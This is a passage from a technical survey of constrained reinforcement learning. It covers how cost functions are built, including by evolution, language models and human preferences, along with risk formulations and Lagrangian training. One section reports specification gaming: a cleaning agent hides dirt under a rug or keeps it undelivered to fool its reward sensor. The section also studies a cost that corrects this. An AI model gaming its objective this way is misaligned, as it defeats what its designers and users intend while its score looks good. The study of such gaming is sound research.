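| 1 if the robot moved closer or kept its distance, otherwise 0 | No violations, very poor return | Almost no violations, very poor return |

The second cost fails because its undiscounted sum over an episode equals the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whatever happened in between. A robot can therefore drive through a hazard and still have a negative total cost if it finishes further away than it started. He et al. attribute the failure to negative costs, which make a limit of zero meaningless. The first row shows that a cost that suits one algorithm can harm the performance of another.

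To avoid designing costs by hand, AutoCost uses an evolutionary search. Each candidate is a neural network with 41 parameters that takes the robot's distance-sensor readings and outputs an extra cost to add to the original one. The search starts with 50 random candidates and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each. It keeps the 10% that lead to the least original cost, changes their parameters at random to make the next 50, and repeats. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest return. The search took 54 hours on a desktop with two graphics cards, compared with about four hours for an ordinary experiment on the same task.

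The winning cost penalizes the robot for being close to a hazard as well as for being in it. With this added cost, both algorithms finished training with no violations on the task used for the search, on other tasks with a different goal or obstacle, and with a wheeled robot in place of the simple Point. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, since CPO failed to learn the task with or without the added cost. Return fell in every case where the added cost eliminated violations. A hand-made safety margin three times the normal size also eliminated them, but it reduced return more.

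These agents never satisfied their training constraint. The sum of the original and added costs stayed above the limit of zero, so the algorithms kept optimizing to reduce it, and the original cost reached zero as a by-product. This was observed over five training runs per task and is not guaranteed. The search automates the shape of the cost function, but a person still has to define the harm, because the search needs the original cost to rank the candidates.

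### Costs written by language models

A language model can write a cost function from a plain-language description of the harm. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave a model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code for the original reward and cost. The model wrote several candidate cost functions, and the researchers added some imperfect ones of their own. After a check for coding errors and a manual review, the system briefly trained an agent with each candidate and scored the results with a function the language model had also written. It then combined the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and passed the combination back to the model for another round.

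On a navigation task, plain PPO entered a hazard 0.22 times per episode. The generated cost reduced this to zero when the system trained each candidate fully before scoring it, and to 0.023 when it scored them early. Early scoring took 8% longer than training plain PPO, while late scoring took 60% longer. The scoring function also mattered. With a different one, also written by the model, late scoring produced an agent that completed the task in only 87% of episodes.

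Wang and colleagues report that their agents were safer than those from five standard safe RL algorithms, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost function. They add the generated cost to the reward as a penalty, so the agent has no cost limit to meet. They also tested on a single task with hazards in fixed positions, where a cost function tailored to that one map could have done well, and used only three training runs per method.

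*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for a harder problem, in which the recorded data contain almost no violations. If a human operator always stops a robot just before it hits something, the recordings end in states that look safe but from which a collision was already unavoidable. An ordinary offline algorithm cannot recognise these states.

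PROCO prompts a language model to write code for an indicator cost that is stricter than the stated rule, so that it also covers states close to the unsafe ones. To pass PROCO's test, the function must flag every one of up to 100 known unsafe examples, and the share of safe examples it flags must fall within a set range. If the function fails, PROCO gives the language model the results and prompts it to try again. PROCO also learns to predict how the robot moves, simulates what could happen after each recorded state, and uses the new cost to label the outcomes.

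Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They counted a task as safe if the average cost per episode was 10 or less. They scaled returns so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest in the recorded data.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Return without PROCO | Return with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
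| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Safety improves a lot, but return also falls a lot, and some of the agents now do very little. Safety got much worse when Xue and colleagues stopped asking for a stricter rule, or when they removed the tests on data. It also depended on which language model they used. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well and DeepSeek R1 did worse, though all three are now old. None of the experiments replaced the language model with a strict rule written by a person, so they are better evidence for using a cautious, tested cost function than for having a language model write it.

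Other researchers have looked for costs that warn of danger directly from images. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) points out that simulators almost always report a cost only after a collision has begun, which is too late for a racing car. In the one simulated lap attempt it plots, a danger score rose several steps before the simulator's cost did. The score came from a ready-made vision-language model, which compares images with written captions. One episode is weak evidence, and two later papers give reasons for doubt. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports safety gains "without anticipation", and *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) argues that this kind of score measures the set of captions used to compute it.

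### Costs inferred from human preferences

People often find it easier to compare two episodes than to write a formula for what makes an episode unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn both the cost function and its limit from such comparisons and from labels marking each episode as safe or unsafe.

The usual tool for learning from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If the learned total costs of two episodes are *C*₁ and *C*₂, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

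$$\Pr(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_2-C_1)}}$$

Training adjusts the cost function until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The safety labels set the zero point, so safe episodes should have a total cost below 0 and unsafe ones above 0.

Li and colleagues argue that a cost learned this way ranks episodes correctly but can get their average wrong, and a CMDP limits the average. The error matters most when a few episodes are far worse than the rest, which is common because one collision often leads to more. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and the tenth costs 150. The average is 24, which breaks a limit of 20. A learned cost that gives the bad episode only 40 still ranks all ten correctly and puts that episode above the limit, but the average falls to 13 and the policy appears safe.

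To fix this, they require unsafe episodes to score above a positive margin δ rather than just above 0, which stretches the upper end of the cost distribution. They also reward the model for giving different episodes clearly different costs, so the agent can tell which changes in behaviour help. Most of the labels come from data collected in advance. During training, people label small batches of new episodes, and the method adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

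The table compares agents trained on the true cost with agents trained on learned costs. All of them use a Lagrange multiplier. Each cell gives the return followed by the true cost.

| Task and limit | True cost | Learned cost with margin | Standard Bradley-Terry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

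With the standard model, the cost exceeded the limit by 20% to 35% on these tasks, as predicted. Adding the margin brought the cost back within the limit. Compared with training on the true cost, this lost almost no return on Goal and Button, about a third on Push, and 10% to 13% on three walking tasks. Agents trained with RLSF, another preference-based method, were instead too cautious. On Button, their cost was only 4, against a limit of 40, but their return was negative.

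Li and colleagues tried a simpler fix on Goal, training the standard model with a stricter limit. This reduced the cost but gave a worse balance of cost and return. This fix also requires the designer to know the true limit, which in a real application exists only implicitly in people's labels. The margin is hard to choose for a similar reason. A starting value of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent overcautious, but the researchers could see this only because they had the true costs to compare with. The method also assumes that people's judgements are correct and consistent.

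### Do constraints only relocate the problem?

All these methods try to make a cost function easier to obtain, but critics object to constrained reinforcement learning in general because it needs one. Designers often fail to get an agent to do what its user intends (the alignment problem) because the reward function leaves something out. The cost function can leave something out too, so critics say that adding a constraint only moves the problem from one function to another.

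Two systems described earlier illustrate this. In the easier version of Safety Gym's Goal task with hazards, the scene also contains a fragile vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it, so an agent can break the vase and still have a perfect safety record. In the highway experiment by Gelo and colleagues, a violation meant getting too close to another vehicle. Under the strictest limit, the car stayed far behind the others and then left the highway.

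Ray and colleagues raised the criticism themselves and gave two replies. They argued that constraints are compatible with methods that learn what people want from data, because the same methods can learn a cost function. Li and colleagues have since provided reasonable evidence for this in simulation. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that separating what the agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both.

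AutoCost offers some evidence that cost functions can be reused, since one found on a single task worked on several others. But all the tasks used the same simulator and the same kind of sensor, and the added cost amounted to little more than "stay further away from obstacles". Neither reply deals with harms that nobody thought to include. Human feedback can catch these only if the people giving it happen to see an example.

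*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) directly tests whether a cost can correct a flawed reward. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. In the test, a robot on a five-by-five grid is supposed to pick up four pieces of dirt, one at a time, and carry each to a bin. Its reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so it can also earn reward by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

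An agent trained only on the sensor's reward covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then introduced a cost of 1 for each piece covered and for any piece still in the robot's possession at the end. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view must have been covered, delivered or kept, so in every episode

$$\text{sensor reward gained}=\text{pieces delivered}+\text{cost}$$

The cost therefore equals the amount by which the sensor overstates the robot's work. An agent trained with this cost covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

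The experiment is weaker evidence for constraints than it appears. Osei subtracted twice the cost from the reward, so the agent trained with a fixed penalty and had no limit to meet. It also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the agent without the cost. The demonstrations may therefore explain much of the improvement, but Osei doesn't report results for training with demonstrations and no cost. Osei trained and tested both agents on the same fixed layout.

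Osei also says that the final agent no longer kept undelivered dirt, but the reported figures include a cost of 1 for an agent that covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode holding a piece. Discounting may have contributed, because with the training discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps later counts for slightly less than 1. Picking up a piece early and never delivering it could therefore still score better than leaving it on the floor. The figures for the agent without the cost are also slightly inconsistent. Its final sensor reading implies that three pieces had disappeared from view, but the check of the equation includes only two.

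Osei derives a guarantee from the equation but does not test it. If something in the system prevents the cost from exceeding *K* in any episode, the robot delivers at least the number of pieces the sensor reports minus *K*. This rules out large-scale cheating, but a robot that does nothing also satisfies the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on listing every way to fool the sensor, which was possible because Osei built the environment and knew them all. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor doesn't cover, the cost function wouldn't count it and the equation would no longer hold. On this evidence, the critics are right that a constraint can't make up for a harm missing from the cost function. But it can remove the separate task of choosing how heavily to weigh the harms the designer has listed.

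## Should the constraint apply to the average, to the worst cases or to every step?

Total cost varies from one episode to the next, so the designer also has to decide how the limit applies to these totals. If it applies only to their average, harmless episodes can offset harmful ones. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports an example with a simulated double pendulum, a jointed arm that has to balance upright. Two methods that limited the average cost learned to do the task well from some starting positions and to act safely when started from others. The average cost met the limit, but some episodes were about as unsafe as those of an agent trained with no constraint.

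### The main formulations

In the formulas below, *C* is the total cost of an episode and *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t*. Wachi and colleagues cover these constraints in their survey:

| Formulation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ |
| Average time in unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]\le d$ |
| Probability of any violation | $\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step})\le\varepsilon$ |
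| Average cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le d_t$ for every *t* |
| Almost-sure total cost | $\Pr(C\le d)=1$ |
| Almost-sure cost at each step | $\Pr(c_t\le d_t)=1$ for every *t* |

"Almost sure" means with probability one. The survey counts seven formulations because it splits the last row into fixed limits and limits that change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is not among the seven, is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. The constraint is

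$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\right\}\le d$$

where (*x*)⁺ is *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess over it. With ε = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Papers use the CVaR level α inconsistently. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), which puts a CVaR limit on a mobile robot, defines α as the share of episodes left out, so α = 0.95 covers the worst 5%. Sootla and colleagues define α the same way but use α = 0.01 to approximate an almost-sure limit. Unless their code follows the opposite convention, that setting covers the worst 99% of episodes and is close to a plain average.

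### The two-route example under each constraint

Suppose each route in the delivery example takes four steps, and route A's cost of 4 comes from an unsafe aisle that adds 1 at every step. As before, route A earns 10 and route B earns 6.

| Constraint | Largest share of trips on route A | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
| Average of at most 1 unsafe step | 25% | 7 |
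| Average cost at most 0.25 at each step | 25% | 7 |
| Average cost of the worst half at most 1 | 12.5% | 6.5 |
| At most a 10% chance of any violation | 10% | 6.4 |
| Total cost at most 1, almost surely | 0% | 6 |
| Cost at most 1 at each step, almost surely | 100% | 10 |

Under the CVaR limit, the robot takes route A once in eight deliveries. The worst four of those eight are the one on route A and three on route B, and their average cost is 1. If the limit covers the worst fraction ε instead of the worst half, the best return is 6 + ε. A designer can therefore use ε to choose any point between the average limit, where the best return is 7, and the almost-sure limit, where it is 6.

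The constraint in the last row permits route A on every trip, although it sounds like the strictest, because no single step costs more than 1. If the whole cost of 4 came from one collision, the same constraint would rule out route A. The average limit of 0.25 per step would then allow route A on only 6.25% of trips, while the limits on total cost would give the same results as before. Per-step limits suit harm that depends on intensity, such as force or speed, while limits on the total suit harm that builds up, such as wear.

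### Which formulations can stand in for others?

A limit on time in unsafe states is just an average limit with an indicator cost. It can also stand in for a limit on the probability of any violation, because of Boole's inequality:

$$\Pr(\text{any violation})\le\sum_t\Pr(\text{violation at step }t)=\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

The left side counts an unsafe episode once, while the right side counts it once for every unsafe step. A designer who wants at most a 10% chance of a violation can therefore limit the average number of unsafe steps to 0.1, but this may be stricter than necessary. Each trip on route A has four unsafe steps, so under this limit the robot could take it only 2.5% of the time and would earn 6.1 instead of 6.4. The two sides are equal if the first violation ends the episode.

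Wachi and colleagues also argue that any limit on average total cost reduces to limits on the average cost at each step. Their argument uses the part of the cost limit that the agent has not yet used, called the remaining allowance here. Without discounting, it is

$$z_t=d-\sum_{k<t}c_k$$

If costs are never negative, the total stays within *d* exactly when each step's cost is no larger than the allowance remaining at that step. The survey averages both sides of this inequality, so the limit on the average cost of step *t* is the average remaining allowance, 𝔼[*z*ₜ].

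Suppose a task has two steps and a limit of 1 on the average total cost. One policy has average costs of 1 and then 0, and another has 0 and then 1, so both are feasible. Fixed per-step limits that accept both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they also accept a policy with costs of 1 and 1, whose total of 2 exceeds the limit. The survey avoids this problem only because its limits depend on the policy, with a second-step limit of 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The algebra is correct, but a designer cannot write these limits down before training, so the result does not let a method built for fixed per-step limits enforce a limit on the average total.

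The same rewriting is more useful when the limit on total cost must hold almost surely. The remaining allowance still depends on what has happened, but the agent can track it by subtracting each cost as it occurs. It cannot observe an average over other episodes this way.

### Sauté RL

Sauté RL, whose name comes from "safety augmented", adds the remaining allowance to the state. The allowance starts at the cost limit and changes after every step:

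$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}$$

Here γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Dividing by it makes the same rule valid at every step. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the rule to subtraction. With a limit of 25, a robot that has spent ten steps in hazards has an allowance of 15 left.

The method then changes the reward:

$$r'_t=\begin{cases}r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0\end{cases}$$

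where *n* is a large number. Since costs are never negative, an allowance that has fallen below zero stays there, and the agent loses *n* at every remaining step. An ordinary algorithm can now train on the new state and reward. The changes are confined to a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the algorithm, and Sootla and colleagues used it with five different algorithms.

The policy needs the remaining allowance as an input because the right action may depend on it. A robot with 20 units left can cut across the corner of a hazard that a robot with 1 unit left should avoid. When the researchers removed this input from the double-pendulum agent, it became overcautious, left much of the limit unused and did the task worse. Removing it mattered little on a simpler pendulum task, where every test episode began in nearly the same position, so the agent's allowance at any given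 time was similar across episodes.

In theory *n* should be infinite, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable score approaches that of the infinite case as *n* grows. But they used 200 for the double pendulum. Raising *n* from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that exceeded the limit, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values made training numerically unstable. The differences were small, so *n* seems easier to set than an ordinary penalty weight.

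The cost limit is the starting value of *z*, so a user can change it after training. Policies trained with a limit of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those limits, apart from a few episodes that exceeded the limit. Training with a random limit between 5 and 100 in each episode reduced these violations.

The theory is about staying within the limit with probability one, which experiments can't establish. On the pendulum tasks, the researchers tested five trained policies on 100 episodes each. Even if none of those 500 episodes exceeds the limit, the true rate of violations could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. On a Safety Gym task, a few episodes did exceed the limit. An almost-sure limit can also be impossible to satisfy. For example, if a gust of wind can always blow a drone into a wall, no policy can reduce the probability of a crash to zero.

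Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) also point out, in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, that Sauté RL's penalty ignores the size of the violation. Exceeding the limit by 1 brings the same penalty as exceeding it by 200 from the same step onwards. An agent that has gone over the limit therefore has no reason to prevent further harm, and learns little from its violations about how to reduce them. The method also doesn't handle several constraints at once or prevent violations during training.

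### Estimating rare violations

A designer who can tolerate a few bad episodes may prefer to limit the probability that the total cost exceeds *d*:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\varepsilon$$

A value-at-risk (VaR) or quantile constraint requires the probability that an episode exceeds the cost limit to be at most ε. With ε = 0.02, at least 98% of episodes must stay within the limit. The constraint doesn't account for how far the others exceed it, whereas conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does.

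Both constraints require the agent to keep track of accumulated cost, because the effect of one more unit depends on the total so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces the idea of adding accumulated cost to the state for CVaR to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. Estimation is the harder problem. If 2% of episodes exceed the limit, a training batch of 500 contains only about ten violations, and the estimated violation rate typically has a relative error of about 31%. A CVaR estimate for the worst 2% also depends on ten episodes.

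Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare three estimators by their relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated. For a batch of *N* episodes, it scales as follows:

| Method | Episodes that inform the estimate | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Count the violations | Those over the limit, a share *p* | 1/(*pN*) |
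| CVaR | The worst fraction ε | 1/(ε*N*) |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost, a share *f* | 1/(*fN*) |

The third method uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total. For a mean below the limit,

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right side to be at most ε gives

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1\right)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2$$

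To estimate σ, the algorithm needs the average of *C*². This isn't a sum of ordinary step costs, but it becomes one if the state includes the cost so far, *y*ₜ. Without discounting,

$$C^2=\sum_t\left(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\right)$$

For step costs of 1 and 2, the terms are 1 and 4 + 4, which add up to 9, or 3². A critic can therefore learn to predict *C*² just as it learns to predict cost.

When costs are dense, as when a robot uses energy at every step, every episode helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and the estimate doesn't get noisier as the designer lowers ε. When costs are sparse, as with rare crashes, most episodes have a total cost of zero, *f* is small, and this advantage largely disappears.

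The inequality has to hold for every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation, so it is very conservative. With ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas about two would be enough for a normal distribution. In the two-route example, with a cost limit of 1 and ε = 0.1, the direct probability limit allows route A on 10% of trips, for a return of 6.4. CVaR allows it on 2.5%, for a return of 6.1, and the Cantelli constraint allows it on about 0.7%, for a return of 6.03. Every trip with any cost breaks the limit in this example, so *f* equals *p* and the Cantelli constraint lowers the return without giving a better estimate.

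Tangri and Calliess tested their method, Canary, with ε = 0.02 on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot had to run on a limited battery, Point had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and an agent had to cross a small grid with icy squares. The table compares Canary with versions of CPO that use the other two estimators. It shows averages over the second half of training for 30 runs per method.

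| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Battery | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Battery | Counting | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Hazards | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Hazards | Counting | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Ice | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Ice | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
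| Ice | Counting | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the fewest violations on each task but also the lowest return of the three. On the battery task, plain PPO had a return of 1,321, sixteen times Canary's, but exceeded the limit in 69% of episodes. On the hazard task, CVaR was as reliable as Canary and had a higher average return, although the difference in return is within statistical noise.

Canary was safe on the battery and hazard tasks partly because it aimed for a margin that it never reached. It was required to keep its mean cost seven standard deviations below the limit, but the median run managed 6.1 on the battery task and 5.0 on the hazard task. Those margins were still enough to keep violations below 2% in most runs. Assuming a normal distribution would have been dangerous, because it predicts a violation rate of around one in a billion on the battery task, where the measured rate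 was one in 500.

### Fitting the tail

A less cautious approach estimates the shape of the tail. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result from extreme value theory: for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which samples exceed a sufficiently high boundary approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution,

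$$\Pr(\text{excess}\le x)\approx1-\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where ξ controls how heavy the tail is and σ its scale. Their algorithm, EVO, fits this curve to costs above the current average. It reads off a high quantile of the excess and requires the average plus that quantile to stay within the limit. In effect, EVO tightens an average limit by a margin that grows when the worst episodes get worse. It also reweights and reuses older data, since recent extreme samples are scarce.

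Twenty samples per fit were enough for EVO to keep the Point robot within a limit of 25 on the Goal task, and training took about 4% longer than with CPO. Each method's score was its return divided by the share of training episodes that broke the limit, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. EVO scored higher than CPO on all eight tasks. It clearly beat Sauté RL on Point Goal (0.275 to 0.192), but its lead was negligible on some walking tasks, such as Ant (0.250 to 0.245).

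The theory gives less assurance than these results suggest, because it applies to boundaries far out in the tail, and an average rarely lies there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones. Their guarantee of "strict constraint satisfaction" also concerns the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit.

### Limiting only the excess

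Moghimi and Ávila Pires apply a utility function to the total cost before averaging. Their main choice ignores any total below the limit and counts only the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-d)^+\big]\le0$$

This penalty grows with the size of the violation, unlike the one in Sauté RL. Taken literally, the constraint forbids the cost of any episode from exceeding *d*, but the algorithm allows a small tolerance, partly because the Lagrange multiplier could otherwise never fall.

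The state includes the cost so far, and the critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost, not just its mean. The researchers used Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task with a wheeled robot and hazards. They trained some agents for a cost limit of 25 and others for random limits between 0 and 30, then tested all of them at 25.

| Trained for | Constraint on | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
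|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many limits | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Many limits | Excess cost | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| 25 only | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| 25 only | Excess cost | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

This is the cleanest evidence here on the choice of formulation, because only the constraint changes within each pair of rows. For agents trained on many limits, constraining the excess cut violations by about three quarters and return by only 2%. For agents trained on one limit, it almost eliminated violations but reduced return by 18%. Some violations probably remained because of the tolerance and the critic's prediction errors.

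The method also works with several costs. On a harder version of the task, the researchers set a separate limit of 15 for each of hazards, contact with vases and moving vases. The agent earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. An agent with a single limit on the combined cost earned a reward of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

### Limiting the peak

If one severe event is the main concern, a designer can limit the highest cost at any step of the episode. Keeping this peak within the limit in every episode is the same as an almost-sure limit at each step. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected peak instead, which is easier to estimate, and shows that the new problem can have a duality gap.

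In one example, an agent can stop, which earns 4 at no cost, or continue, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and gives it the same choice again. The discount factor is 0.9, so continuing forever earns 80. The expected peak cost is limited to 0.4. A policy that makes a fresh random choice at each step can therefore continue with probability at most 0.8, which earns 25.7. The lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is 64.8, far above what such a policy can achieve.

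Memory removes this gap. Once the agent has continued, its peak is 0.5, and continuing again does not raise it. A policy with memory can therefore continue with probability 0.8 at the first step and, if it does, always continue after that, which earns 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8. With average costs, such memory would bring no benefit.

The example also shows that an agent can satisfy a limit on the expected peak while exceeding that limit in most episodes. The peak is 0.5 in 80% of episodes, above the limit of 0.4. To keep every episode within 0.4, a designer would have to make the agent stop at once.

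Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid the Lagrangian by switching between updates that raise return and updates that lower the predicted peak. They also vary gravity at random during training so that the policy works in conditions unlike those in the simulator. On a task where a cart balances a pole, their agents kept the peak within its limit when gravity changed, even without this varied training, while a Lagrangian agent did not. On a running task, the agent trained with varied gravity stayed within its limit and had the highest return when gravity changed. The agents it was compared with had trained only with normal gravity, so this result is weak evidence about the choice of constraint.

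### What existing software supports

Designers often choose a formulation because software for it already exists. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues listed the available code for methods under all seven formulations. General packages such as OmniSafe and SafePO mostly offered methods that limit the average cost, plus Sauté RL and a related method for almost-sure limits on the total cost. For the methods listed under the other formulations, the only code was what had been released with individual papers, if any.

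Software for average limits can also enforce several other constraints if a wrapper adds the right information about past steps to the state, so the choice of constraint matters less than it seems. The table assumes no discounting.

| Aim | Added to the state | Cost given to the algorithm | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most an ε chance of any violation | Whether one has occurred | 1 at the first violation | ε |
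| At most an ε chance that the total exceeds *d* | Cost so far | 1 when the total first exceeds *d* | ε |
| Worst fraction ε averages at most *d* | Cost so far | Each step's addition to (*C* − η)⁺ | ε(*d* − η) |

In the last row, the designer chooses η between 0 and *d*. For any such η, a policy that meets the average limit also meets the CVaR limit, but a poorly chosen η makes the constraint stricter than necessary. In the two-route example, η = 0 with a limit of 0.5 gives the correct answer of 12.5%.

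The new costs are often sparse, which makes them as hard to learn from as the terminal costs described earlier. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that training for CVaR often needs workarounds, such as capping rewards, partly because of this sparsity. Algorithms for average limits also often miss their targets, and a small miss matters more when the limit is 0.02 than when it is 25.

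Benchmarks also favour average limits. They usually compare the returns of agents whose average cost is within 25. By this rule, the best of the four agents in the excess-cost comparison is the one with a return of 36.8, which exceeded the limit in about a third of its episodes. The agent that exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes ranks last. A designer who cares about individual episodes therefore also needs to know how often each method exceeds the limit, and by how much.

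## How do the main training algorithms enforce a limit on average cost?

An algorithm has to run a policy to measure its average cost, so the cost of each updated policy is unknown until it runs. Lagrangian methods measure the cost and then change the weight they put on it. Trust-region methods predict the cost of the next policy and keep each update small so that the prediction stays accurate. Penalty and switching methods respond to cost only when the policy exceeds the limit.

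### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

The minimum over λ enforces the limit. If a policy's cost exceeds *d*, raising λ lowers its score without bound, so the policy can never have the highest score. If its cost is below *d*, the score is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return.

In practice the algorithm alternates between a small step on the policy and a small step on λ, an approach that Roy and colleagues trace to work by Uzawa and others in 1958. The derivative of the objective with respect to λ is *d* − *J*_c(π), so a downhill step of size η gives

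$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

Each round of PPO-Lagrangian runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages the cost, updates λ by this rule, and then uses PPO to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. If there are several constraints, each has its own λ.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the weighted sum would be out of date whenever the multiplier λ changed. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise cause large, destabilising changes to the policy. At λ = 9, for example, the update puts 10% of its weight on reward and 90% on cost.

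### Why the multiplier oscillates

In the two-route example, route A earns 10 at a cost of 4, route B earns 6 at no cost, and the limit is 1. If the robot fully adapts to each new multiplier λ, it always takes A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. With λ starting at 0 and a step size of 0.15, training goes as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Route | Cost | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
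| 1 | 0 | A | 4 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | A | 4 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | A | 4 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 1.35 | B | 0 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 1.20 | B | 0 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 1.05 | B | 0 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 0.90 | A | 4 | +0.45 |

From round 3 onwards, the multiplier repeats the values 0.90, 1.35, 1.20 and 1.05. The robot takes route A in one round out of four, so its average cost over the cycle is 1 and its average return is 7, which match the best constrained policy. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this, which is the problem that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found. The policy that always takes A has four times the permitted cost, and the other three have a return of 6 when 7 is possible. A designer who stops training at a random point in the cycle has a one-in-four chance of deploying the policy that always takes A.

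The average comes out right because the multiplier is a running total of past excess cost. Starting from zero, after *K* rounds,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\le\frac{\lambda_K}{\eta K}$$

As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks towards zero. In the example, λ never exceeds 1.35, so the excess never adds up to more than 9, however long training lasts. This guarantee applies to the sequence of policies as a whole, so the last policy may still exceed the limit. A designer could save the four policies and choose one at random for each delivery, which would meet the limit exactly, but if the policies are neural networks, the designer would have to store and run several of them.

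With a smaller step size of 0.01, the multiplier stays much closer to 1, but the robot still switches between costs of 4 and 0. It also takes route A for 34 rounds before first trying B, compared with three rounds at a step size of 0.15. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for these methods assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which means that many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

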